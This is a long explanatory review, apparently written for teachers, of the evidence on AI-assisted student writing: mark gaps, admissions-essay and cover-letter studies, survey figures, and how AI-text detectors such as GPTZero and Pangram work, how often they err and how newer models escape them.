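Nobody has cleanly separated the honest advantage of working unsupervised from the effect of cheating. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of two online courses in which average marks were 13.5 and 18.6 points lower under webcam supervision than in earlier, unsupervised terms. That difference includes any cheating the cameras prevented, so the honest advantage is presumably smaller. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* pools 49 studies of ability tests and reports a much smaller effect, with unsupervised people scoring 0.20 standard deviations higher. The advantage was largest on tasks with answers that people could easily look up. Essays are closer to those tasks than reasoning tests are, since students are supposed to look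 things up.

Exam anxiety widens the gap between essay and exam marks by lowering the supervised mark. Topaz and Bahl cite a review that puts the correlation between anxiety and test performance among students in higher education at −0.24. In a class with a standard deviation of 14 points, a student one standard deviation more anxious than average would score about 3 points lower. This may overstate the effect of anxiety, since badly prepared students have reason to be anxious. Anxiety is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap for a typical student, but its effect may be larger for a student who freezes in exams.

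Interest is harder to put a number on. Students can often choose an essay question, and a student who has been bored all year may finally get one about something they care about. Tutoring and human editing can also lift an essay without any AI. A friend who points out that the argument is backwards may be worth more marks than a chatbot that fixes the commas. (Whether professionally edited prose sets off AI-text detectors is a separate matter.)

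Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones, can mislead a teacher who compares a student's marks. If a student gets 55 on a single exam in a class that averages 65, and then 80 on an essay, part of the low exam mark is probably bad luck. With a correlation of 0.75 between exams, the best guess for the student's next exam is 57.5, so the essay is a little less surprising than it looked. The essay's high mark probably includes some good luck too. If the next essay gets 68, the drop doesn't confirm that the student had help with the first, because we should expect a drop even if the student wrote both alone.

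Students also improve. Kamalov, Sulieman and Santandreu Calonge (2021), in *Machine learning based approach to exam cheating detection*, describe two students who both score 95 on a final exam. One had earlier marks of 50, 61, 70, 79 and 90, and the other had 79, 90, 70, 61 and 50. Both averaged 70 before the final, so a teacher who compares the 95 only with the average sees the same 25-point jump for each. But the 95 looks natural after the steady climb and very odd after the decline.

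Kamalov and colleagues trained a program to predict each student's final mark from the earlier marks in order, and to flag the final marks furthest from its predictions. On real grades, it caught all the abnormal marks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the rest. However, they set it to flag 9 percent of students because they knew that 10 of the 110 marks were abnormal, which a teacher would not know. They also say that a student may earn an unusually high mark through hard work, so a person must investigate every flag.

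### Gaps since ChatGPT

Several studies suggest that supervised and unsupervised marks have moved further apart since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023), students averaged 83.1 on online exams and 53.8 on campus. The gap averaged 29.3 points, with a standard deviation of 20, so a 25-point gap was slightly smaller than average. When the final exam repeated problems from the online exams, students scored 39 points lower on them the second time. Besides AI, students could have used the homework site Chegg, which had solutions to nine of the ten questions on the last online exam, each of which took about a minute to find.

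The Norwegian study *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) follows 1,066 students who took a course on organisation and leadership between 2021 and 2025. Up to 2024 they had a take-home exam, and about 3 to 6 percent failed each year. In 2025 the university moved the exam into a supervised room without books or internet, and 18.4 percent failed. The share of students with top grades hardly changed. AI may have been helping weak students pass, or weak students may suffer most from time limits and having nothing to look up. The study allows for both explanations. Failures were also rare in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was available, so the take-home format must explain a good part of the earlier pass rate.

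*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.50 between homework and midterm marks in business calculus, but only 0.19 to 0.29 in a more advanced calculus course. In one linear algebra class it was −0.18, so students with better homework tended to do slightly worse in the exam. Treating this as a "smoking gun" for dependence on AI, as the paper does, seems too strong, because Topaz and Bahl found that randomly shuffling the marks of the 59 students at Brown produces correlations from about −0.25 to 0.26.

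Working time offers a cleaner comparison than marks. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on the word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to the graph problems in unsupervised maths assessments, but did not fall in supervised ones. A harder exam or a nervous class would not produce that pattern, so AI is the likely cause.

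The law school's 8.1 percent is therefore probably too low for a course today. But these studies mix students who used AI with students who didn't, so they can't show how often a student now produces a 25-point gap without it. The teacher needs that figure, and the law school data may still be the closest available estimate.

### How testing bodies treat large gains

The companies that run the American college admissions tests have thought about this problem for decades because students often retake the tests. ACT, one of these companies, reports that 56 percent of students who retake its test raise their overall score, while the rest stay level or drop. *When SAT and ACT Scores Are Called Into Question*, by the tutoring firm Applerouth, reports that about 25 of the firm's students each year gain at least 330 points on the SAT, which has a maximum of 1600, or at least 9 on the ACT. Typically,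 no more than one of them has a score flagged. The firm sells tutoring and doesn't say how many students it has, so its figures show that such gains occur but not how common they are.

A public dispute arose over an 18-year-old whose SAT score rose 330 points, from 900 to 1230. She said she had studied, and she supplied letters from a teacher and a tutor. Her lawyers said the College Board, which owns the SAT, reviewed her score because of the size of the gain. The College Board said its letter to her never mentioned the gain. The letter cited substantial agreement between her answers and those of other test takers. The College Board says it never flags scores for gains, according to The Hill's *College Board invalidates student’s SAT after she retakes test and improves scores*.

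The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which handled security for the SAT, said in a statement carried by Newser that it does not cancel scores "based on a score gain alone". Good Morning America reported that ETS does consider inconsistency with earlier scores, among other things.

ACT seems to work in a similar way. *FACT SHEET* (2026), from FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, tells accused students that ACT's first letter usually includes a chart of the score gain. But the sheet also advises them to ask for the comparison with another student's answers and the analysis of erasures. Under ACT's *Investigating Testing Irregularities*, a student whose score is in doubt may send in documents, take a free private retest or cancel the score. If the student sends documents, a panel considers the "totality of the evidence".

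Testing companies can interpret a jump in scores much better than a teacher can, because they supervise their tests, keep the format the same, and have records of very large numbers of retakes. If they don't treat a jump as sufficient evidence of cheating, a teacher has less reason to treat a difference between an exam and an essay that way.

### What makes a baseline usable

A usable baseline includes several pieces of work. In Topaz and Bahl's model, the difference between a new mark and a single earlier mark has a standard deviation of about 10 points. Comparing the new mark with the average of four earlier marks reduces this to about 8. Adding more earlier marks helps little, because the new mark still varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

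The earlier work should also be of the same kind. Topaz and Bahl say that a comparison needs a disputed assessment and a trusted one designed to measure the same thing. Exams and essays measure overlapping but different skills, and the law school students who did 25 points better in the exam show that the difference can go either way. For an essay, the best comparison is other essays of similar length, on similar material and written with similar time and access to sources.

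The record of a student's past marks should be recent, and the teacher should look at the marks in order, since an average hides improvement. Old marks can also mislead because grading changes. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* describes an analysis by Igor Chirikov of marks at a large Texas university, in which the share of A grades in AI-exposed courses rose 13 percentage points from its 2022 level. A student's 65 from a few years ago and a 75 today may represent the same standing in the class.

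It is hard to find a comparison text that is both certain to be the student's own and written under similar conditions. The work most like a take-home essay is another take-home essay, but a chatbot may have helped with that one too. Supervised work is more certain to be the student's own, but the difference in conditions is enough to produce large gaps in quality. Take-home essays from before ChatGPT avoid both problems, but they are now at least four years old, and most undergraduates wrote theirs at school. The best compromise is probably an essay that the student writes in class over several sessions, with notes and sources to hand, but few teachers have one on file when they start to wonder about an unexpectedly good essay.

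## Has AI separated the quality of a text from the ability of its writer?

Few teachers know what a particular student could have written without help. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing thousands of texts written before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with thousands written after. If a population's writing suddenly improves while the people in it stay much the same, AI is the likely reason, and good writing has become weaker evidence of the writer's ability.

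### A master's program that banned AI

The most detailed comparison is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which analysed 7,462 applications submitted to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Applicants wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had not received prohibited help with writing or translation. From 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

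Isley and colleagues ran the essays through the detector GPTZero and counted only those it labelled "AI written" with high confidence. That label covers human drafts that AI has rewritten as well as text that AI composed from scratch. They then repeated the analysis with a second detector, Pangram.

| Year of application | Applicants with a flagged essay (GPTZero) | Applicants with a flagged essay (Pangram) | Share of essays flagged (GPTZero) |
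|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% | 9.0% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% | 29.4% |

The first three rows show how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing. ChatGPT came out the day before the 2022 deadline, so almost any flag in those years must be a mistake, and there were few. Unless people who write unaided now sound much more like chatbots than they did in 2020, errors can explain only a small part of the later figures. The true share of applicants who broke the rule is probably higher than 56 percent, since that figure leaves out essays that mix human and AI text. Including the essays that GPTZero confidently labelled "mixed" raises the 2025 figure to 71.5 percent, but this broader count would have wrongly flagged 3 to 4 percent of applicants before ChatGPT.

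In 2025, 69.3 percent of international applicants had at least one essay flagged by GPTZero, compared with 38.6 percent of domestic applicants. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero made more mistakes on international applicants' essays in the earlier years, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in AI use.

Among both international and domestic applicants, the flagged share was about the same at low, middle and high scores on the verbal section of the GRE, a standard graduate admissions test. A reader who suspected only the applicants whose essays were better than their test scores suggested would have missed many strong applicants who used AI.

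### Polish improved more than substance

To measure quality, Isley and colleagues had a language model score each essay on seven criteria, including grammar, clarity, voice and evidence of leadership. Five of the program's admissions officers also rated up to 100 essays each, and the researchers weighted the seven scores to best match the officers' ratings. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for them.

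Essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, especially among international applicants. Most of the improvement was in grammar, style and clarity, where by 2025 international applicants had gained roughly twice as much as domestic ones. The gains remained after the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores and many other characteristics, so a stronger pool of applicants does not explain them. Scores for substance rose less, and some, such as leadership, had begun to rise before ChatGPT's release.

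AI therefore seems to have separated polish from ability much more clearly than it has separated ideas from ability. A fluent application essay used to be fairly good evidence that the applicant could write fluent English. It was much weaker evidence in this program's 2025 applications, particularly for applicants who had grown up speaking another language.

### What the admissions officers noticed

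The program admitted applicants with flagged essays less often, even though AI had improved the essays. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 applicant characteristics, the penalty was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user, who had 2.32 flagged essays. When they also compared essays of similar quality, the penalty grew to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical user, because the improvement in quality had offset part of it.

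These estimates don't prove that using AI lowered anyone's chances. About four-fifths of the original gap disappeared once the researchers took the applicants' other characteristics into account, and something missing from the files could explain some of the rest. Adjusting for essay quality is also risky, because AI use itself changes the quality. The result depends on the method too. A simpler comparison, between applicants with any flagged essay and those with none, gives a penalty of 3.6 points with GPTZero's labels and 6.0 with Pangram's. The evidence for some penalty is better than the evidence for its size. (Isley and colleagues left out decisions from the 2025 cycle because the program had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.)

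The admissions office didn't use detection software, so any penalty for AI use had to come from its readers. To test whether these readers could recognise AI writing, Isley and colleagues gave the five officers 100 essays from 2023 and 2024. GPTZero had flagged half of them, and the other half came from applicants with similar profiles. The officers rated each essay on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI".

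The officers' ratings had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70, which means that if you picked one flagged and one unflagged essay at random, the flagged one would have the higher AI rating about seven times in ten, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When an officer leaned towards AI, GPTZero had flagged the essay 67.8 percent of the time and classified it as human or mixed the rest of the time. One officer rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human". Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so these figures measure agreement with GPTZero, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

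The officers also gave lower marks for quality to the essays they suspected, even when the researchers compared essays with similar computed quality. Whether GPTZero had flagged an essay made no detectable difference to its marks. An applicant who wrote every word but sounded like a chatbot may therefore have lost as much as one who used a chatbot. But this evidence comes from five readers, and they may have been responding to real weaknesses that the quality score missed.

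### Cover letters as evidence of ability

Employers read cover letters for much the same reason that admissions officers read essays. Tailoring a letter to a job takes effort, and capable, interested applicants are more likely to think it worthwhile. Economists call this signalling. The letter is useful evidence only if writing it takes weak applicants more effort than strong ones, and AI makes it nearly effortless for both.

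Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect in 2.7 million applications for coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250 on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one engaged with the particular job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26. By 2024, it helped as much as a price cut of about $15.

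Before ChatGPT, employers were right to care about the proposals. When a worker spent longer on an application, the proposal was usually more specific to the job, and the worker was more likely to finish the job with a five-star review. This was true even though the average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal.

By 2024, better proposals on Freelancer no longer predicted better reviews, so employers could not use them to tell who would do the job well. Proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike.

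Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of that tool, which Freelancer launched in April 2023 for workers on certain paid plans. They had data on more than 5 million cover letters for programming and internet marketing jobs, including which ones workers had written with the tool, which employers could not see. They measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job by how many of its important words also appeared in the job post.

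Workers with access to Freelancer's tool started sending more closely tailored letters, and those who had sent generic letters before improved most. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52 percent. That figure compares the market before and after the launch, without a control market. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not be the only cause.

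Workers who didn't use the tool were affected too. The link weakened by 70 percent for letters written with it and by 36 percent for the rest. Some of the remaining letters were probably written with ChatGPT, so 36 percent may overstate the effect on people who wrote their own. Even so, an employer who can't tell which letters involved AI has reason to give every good letter less weight, including the ones that took effort.

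### Does the loss of this signal change who gets hired?

Employers on Freelancer began to rely more on a worker's record. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation scores and callbacks became 22 percent stronger. They saw no clear change in the share of jobs filled, the share completed, or the wages paid in the months after the launch. Employers may have replaced a weakened source of information with one that worked about as well.

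Galdin and Silbert are more pessimistic, because in their model reputation and the other visible facts about a worker explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. When they simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19 percent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Nobody has observed these changes, which come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT. In the real market, proposals still had some value to employers in 2024.

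The two results are compatible, because the number of completed jobs could stay the same while different people did them, and Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the people hired. Most workers on Freelancer also have little track record. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84 percent of applicants had never won a job on the site. A school-leaver applying to university similarly has few other ways to show what they can do.

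### Complex prose and weak research

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. To identify papers that probably had AI help, they compared the wording of each abstract with human abstracts from before 2023 and with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality.

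More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, and a lower chance among papers with signs of it. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference. A reader who took complex writing as a sign of good research would have been right more often than not about papers with no sign of AI help, but misled about the others.

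This doesn't show that AI made the research worse. Researchers with weak results may have relied more on AI, so their papers would have had more complex prose but been rejected because of the results. The detection method covered only abstracts and would have missed heavily edited AI text. The data also end in mid-2024, and newer models write differently. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on a researcher's or university's reputation when the writing no longer helps them judge a paper, much as employers on Freelancer turned to work records.

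In a field where the typical author writes well, an AI-written paper may look worse than its author's usual work. *More Versus Better, Part III*, by a task force at the management journal *Organization Science*, reports that submissions have risen 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, mainly because of AI-generated text that is worse than human writing. Editors reject most of the AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers.

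Varied wording may also have become a poorer guide to varied thinking. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants before and after ChatGPT. They found that the wording became more diverse while the ideas became more alike. An admissions officer who treated unusual vocabulary as a sign of original thinking would now be wrong more often.

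### How many people hand in AI text?

Handing in AI text has become more common among UK undergraduates, though it is still much rarer than other uses of AI. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 12 percent had put AI text directly into their work, up from 8 percent in the 2025 edition of the same survey and 3 percent in the 2024 edition. They also found that 94 percent had used AI to help with assessed work, up from 89 percent in the 2025 edition and just over half in the 2024 edition. Students gave the latest answers in December 2025, so the latest figures are already a year old.

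American surveys differ widely on how many school pupils use AI for schoolwork. Stuff reports a College Board finding that 84 percent of high school students used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with help from chatbots. CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* reports that another 21 percent in the Pew survey did some of their schoolwork this way, 23 percent a little, and 45 percent none. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, and "help" in either could mean anything from explaining a sum to writing an essay.

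Applicants' own accounts also suggest much less AI text than detectors find. Isley and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 30 percent of college applicants said they had used generative AI to help write their personal essays. A fifth of those, or 6 percent of all applicants surveyed, said they had used it to produce a final draft. The 56 percent in the master's program comes from a later year and an older, more international group. It also includes people who had AI rewrite their own draft, and they might not say that AI wrote their essay. Some people presumably don't admit to breaking a rule, even in a survey.

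AI text is now also common outside education. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 33 percent of web pages solely in English contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 17 percent of pages with no English.

### Which texts, though?

In 2017, Clare and colleagues thought 3 percent was a reasonable guess for the share of students who bought work. Help that can lift an essay well above its writer's usual level is now free or cheap, and far more people use it. Students still freeze in exams, improve over a year and choose topics they love, so innocent mismatches are probably as common as before. But they must now make up a smaller share of all mismatches, so a teacher who notices a mismatch has more reason to suspect AI than one did ten years ago.

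However, the teacher can't tell from this which texts AI improved. The average quality of the master's essays could have risen because AI improved a few of them a lot or many of them a little. Some applicants who used AI already had high verbal scores, so their essays may not have looked out of place. Some who didn't use it wrote well enough to attract suspicion.

Even a person known to use AI may have written a particular text without it. In 2025, 56 percent of the master's applicants had a flagged essay, but only 29 percent of the essays were flagged. On Freelancer, 65 percent of workers with access to the AI tool tried it, but they used it for only 19 percent of their letters. About 47 percent of workers used it for fewer than a tenth of their letters, and about 26 percent used it for more than nine-tenths.

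Figures for a group are even less useful for judging one of its members. An admissions officer who learns that 69 percent of international applicants had a flagged essay can't tell from that figure whether a particular applicant who writes polished English is among the 31 percent who had none, so it isn't enough reason to distrust that applicant.

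## How do AI-text detectors work, and how often are they wrong?

The estimates of AI use in the master's applications came from GPTZero and Pangram, two commercial detectors that rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT. Detectors used to be much worse. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) reports that GPTZero correctly classified 98.1 percent of human research abstracts but caught only 24.3 percent of the ones ChatGPT wrote. GPTZero's makers have since replaced its detection method.

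### Three kinds of detector

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text to find how probable each word was. After "the results were statistically", for example, a model will give "significant" a high probability and "embarrassing" a tiny one. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number for a text of n words:

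perplexity = [1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a phrase the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. They multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely words each time. A less predictable phrase, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.02, has a perplexity of about 18.

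Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, is some evidence of AI. GPTZero relied on this in 2023, according to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023). It calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model, and also measured "burstiness", meaning how much the perplexity varied from sentence to sentence. Perplexity tends to vary less in chatbot text than in human writing. But people can write predictable prose too. Schnell points out that technical fields encourage standard phrases, and that careful writers may remove oddities that would raise their text's perplexity.

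Some detectors compare probabilities instead of relying on perplexity, a single measure of how surprising a text is. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company that makes the GPTZero detector, describes one called Binoculars. It addresses a problem caused by having the finished text but not the request behind it. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a lighthouse keeper who breeds llamas, the word "llamas" is very improbable without the request, so the story has a high perplexity even though a chatbot wrote it.

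Binoculars corrects for this with a second language model. It measures how surprising the story's words are to one model, then divides that by how surprising the other model's predictions for the same positions would be. If the average surprise is 3.0 for the story and 3.2 for the predictions, the ratio is 0.94, so the words are no more surprising than what a language model would probably have written. A person's llama story might score 4.0 against 3.2, a ratio of 1.25 (again, the numbers are invented). Another detector, DetectGPT, replaces some of the words in a text and checks how much the text's probability changes.

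Most commercial detectors now use trained classifiers, programs that learn from texts labelled "human" or "AI". If "underscores" appears in 40 of every 1,000 AI essays and 4 of every 1,000 human ones, the program learns to count it as a small sign of AI. It combines a very large number of these signs, including many that nobody could describe.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built classifiers to detect AI text. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell 3,164 human research abstracts apart from one AI rewrite of each. Then they ran it on other human abstracts and set the cut-off at the score that only 1 percent of them exceeded. Raising the cut-off reduces false accusations but causes the detector to miss more AI text.

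GPTZero's makers trained their current detector on millions of documents, including 16 million news articles and 234,000 essays. A classifier may learn incidental features of its training data. In one dataset that Adam and colleagues describe, the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts were tidy, so a classifier could score well by recognising tidiness. GPTZero's makers try to remove such clues, but formatting can still affect the result. When Isley and colleagues stripped headers, essay prompts and leftover formatting from the application essays, the label changed for 1,015 essays (2.7 percent), 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

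Detectors based on probabilities have become less reliable, partly because they usually rely on older language models. In a test by a competitor, Adam and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 41.9 percent of AI essays and none of the AI abstracts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Nakajima and Mizuno, who sell no detector, also found that four freely available detectors, including Binoculars, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every model they tried.

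### The limit on any detector

However good the method, no detector can reliably separate texts that people and language models are equally likely to produce. Schnell derives the limit as follows. Suppose half of all texts come from people and half from AI, and call the probability that each source produces a particular text x P_H(x) and P_A(x). Give the detector perfect knowledge of both. Its best strategy is to name whichever source is more likely to produce x. It's then wrong whenever x came from the other source, which adds ½ × min(P_H(x), P_A(x)) to its error rate. Over all possible texts:

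smallest average error = ½ × Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))

The sum is the overlap between human and AI writing. The total variation distance, TV, measures their separation and equals half the sum of the differences |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|. The smaller of two numbers a and b is always ½(a + b − |a − b|), and each source's probabilities add up to 1, so the overlap equals 1 − TV. Therefore:

smallest average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

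Imagine that only three essays could ever exist:

| Essay | Probability from a person | Probability from AI | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The overlap is 0.5, so TV is also 0.5 and the smallest average error is 25 percent. The best detector would call A human and C AI, and could only guess about B. If TV were 0, every essay would be like B and the detector could do no better than a coin toss. Perfect detection needs a TV of 1, which means that people could never write anything AI might write.

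Schnell describes two readings of this limit. Sadasivan and colleagues emphasise that the distance can shrink, and they showed experimentally that rewriting AI text can substantially lower detection. Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much more evidence a detector needs if some distance remains. Suppose 60 percent of AI paragraphs have a certain feature, but only 40 percent of human ones do. A judgement from one paragraph will be wrong 40 percent of the time. Going by the majority of 25 paragraphs, it will be wrong about 15 percent of the time, and with 101 paragraphs about 2 percent. (This assumes that the paragraphs are independent, which paragraphs by one writer on one topic are not.)

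Both readings are consistent with the formula, but they differ on which circumstances matter more in practice. That depends on how long the text is and how it has been changed since AI produced it. Extra length can't make the best possible detector worse, but the formula doesn't guarantee that its error will approach zero.

There is also no single total variation distance between human and AI text. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently, and so do two language models, or one model given two different prompts. A detector that separates human from AI text very well in one test may therefore not do so in another.

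Nobody can calculate TV for real prose, but testing a detector gives a rough minimum. The detector's average error, which is half the sum of its false positive rate and its miss rate, can't fall below the limit set by TV, so TV must be at least the detector's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. If a detector catches 97 percent of the AI texts in a collection and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones, TV for texts like those is at least about 0.96.

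### How accurate are commercial detectors now?

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors, GPTZero, Pangram and Originality, on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, taken from news articles, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models each wrote a matching version of every passage. With the cut-off score set at the midpoint of the scale, all three detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the human passages as AI-written, but Originality missed more than a third of the passages by one model, Claude Opus 4.

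GPTZero objected that the test used the wrong score from its software, an average of sentence scores that is not meant for classifying whole documents. The company reran the test with its recommended score and a newer version of its detector, and came out ahead. Adam and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked for GPTZero, also tested the detector on new sets of 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts, including a set of essays.

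| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, six genres | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| | Originality | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Vendor's rerun by GPTZero | GPTZero | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| | Originality | 0.1% | 18.7% |
| | Pangram | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Vendor's test on essays, Adam and colleagues | GPTZero | under 1% | 0.3% |

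Detectors tend to score best in tests run by their own vendors. Pangram's own *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports 99 percent accuracy for its detector and less than 95 percent for every commercial rival. Adam and colleagues admit that differing test sets create a risk of cherry-picking, and that detectors do better on texts like the ones they were trained on.

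*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) independently tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and both classified every text correctly. But with only 200 human texts, a detector with an actual false positive rate as high as 1.5 percent could still misclassify none of them. The human texts also came from a public collection, so the detectors' makers may have trained on some of them.

The application essays are a better test for a teacher's purposes because they were private and students wrote them under pressure to do well. Isley and colleagues show how much the false positive rate depends on what counts as a flag. The ranges below cover the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT.

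| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with a wrongly flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

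A teacher who treats "mixed" as proof of AI use will therefore make at least ten times as many false accusations with Pangram as one who acts only on "AI". Each applicant wrote five essays, so the risk per applicant is higher than the risk per essay, and it grows with the number of essays. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree has about a 4 percent chance of at least one false flag. At 1 percent, the chance is about 33 percent. These figures assume that errors are random, but some people's ordinary style may cause them repeatedly. The next section discusses who those people are.

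All these false positive rates were measured on writing that predates chatbots, because we can't be sure a person wrote later text. Karr and colleagues found that neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any of 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent. Much of that rise is probably due to AI use, but some could come from people who have picked up chatbots' habits by reading AI text.

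### New models can escape detection

Missed AI text is now a bigger problem than human text wrongly flagged as AI, according to the largest recent audit. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each abstract to its main points and write a new one from them. In September 2026 they ran 400 rewrites from each model and 5,000 human abstracts through the detector Pangram.

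Pangram flagged only one of the 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5, but 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released in August 2026. A rewrite counted as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, which is the counting method most favourable to Pangram. The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5 percent in the social sciences to 45.2 percent in the health sciences. Pangram has since replaced the tested version, so its current error rates may be lower.

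Muse-Glimmer's writing isn't inherently harder to tell from a person's. A classifier that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on some of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4 percent of the rest while flagging about 1 percent of human abstracts, so the total variation distance (TV) between the rewrites and the human abstracts is at least about 0.96. The mathematical limit would have allowed Pangram to catch nearly all of the rewrites, but Pangram had not learned the patterns in this model's writing.

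Their own classifiers failed in the same way. When they trained one on a company's older models and tested it on the company's next model, it usually caught more than 85 percent of the rewrites. But the rate dropped to 26.6 percent for GPT-5 and 3.8 percent for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Training only on new models doesn't solve the problem, because classifiers trained on OpenAI's latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

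They also could not reliably detect text from every model without flagging many human abstracts. They ran 23 classifiers, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the AI text, but it also flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

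Institutions already act on such results. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen papers in one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 of them, 18.4 percent of the track, without review. For a teacher, a "human" label on an essay is fairly weak evidence that a student wrote it, particularly if a new model has just come out. A flag from a well-tested detector is much stronger evidence about the wording, because the detector so rarely flags human text. (How probable AI use then becomes depends on the base rate, the subject of a later section.)

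A second detector is only a limited check on the first. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a study co-written by the makers of Pangram, ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. The detectors disagreed about 118 articles. Of these, GPTZero labelled 108 human that Pangram had labelled AI, which is more than a fifth of the articles Pangram flagged. Even when two detectors agree, they may be responding to the same features of the text.

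### Short texts

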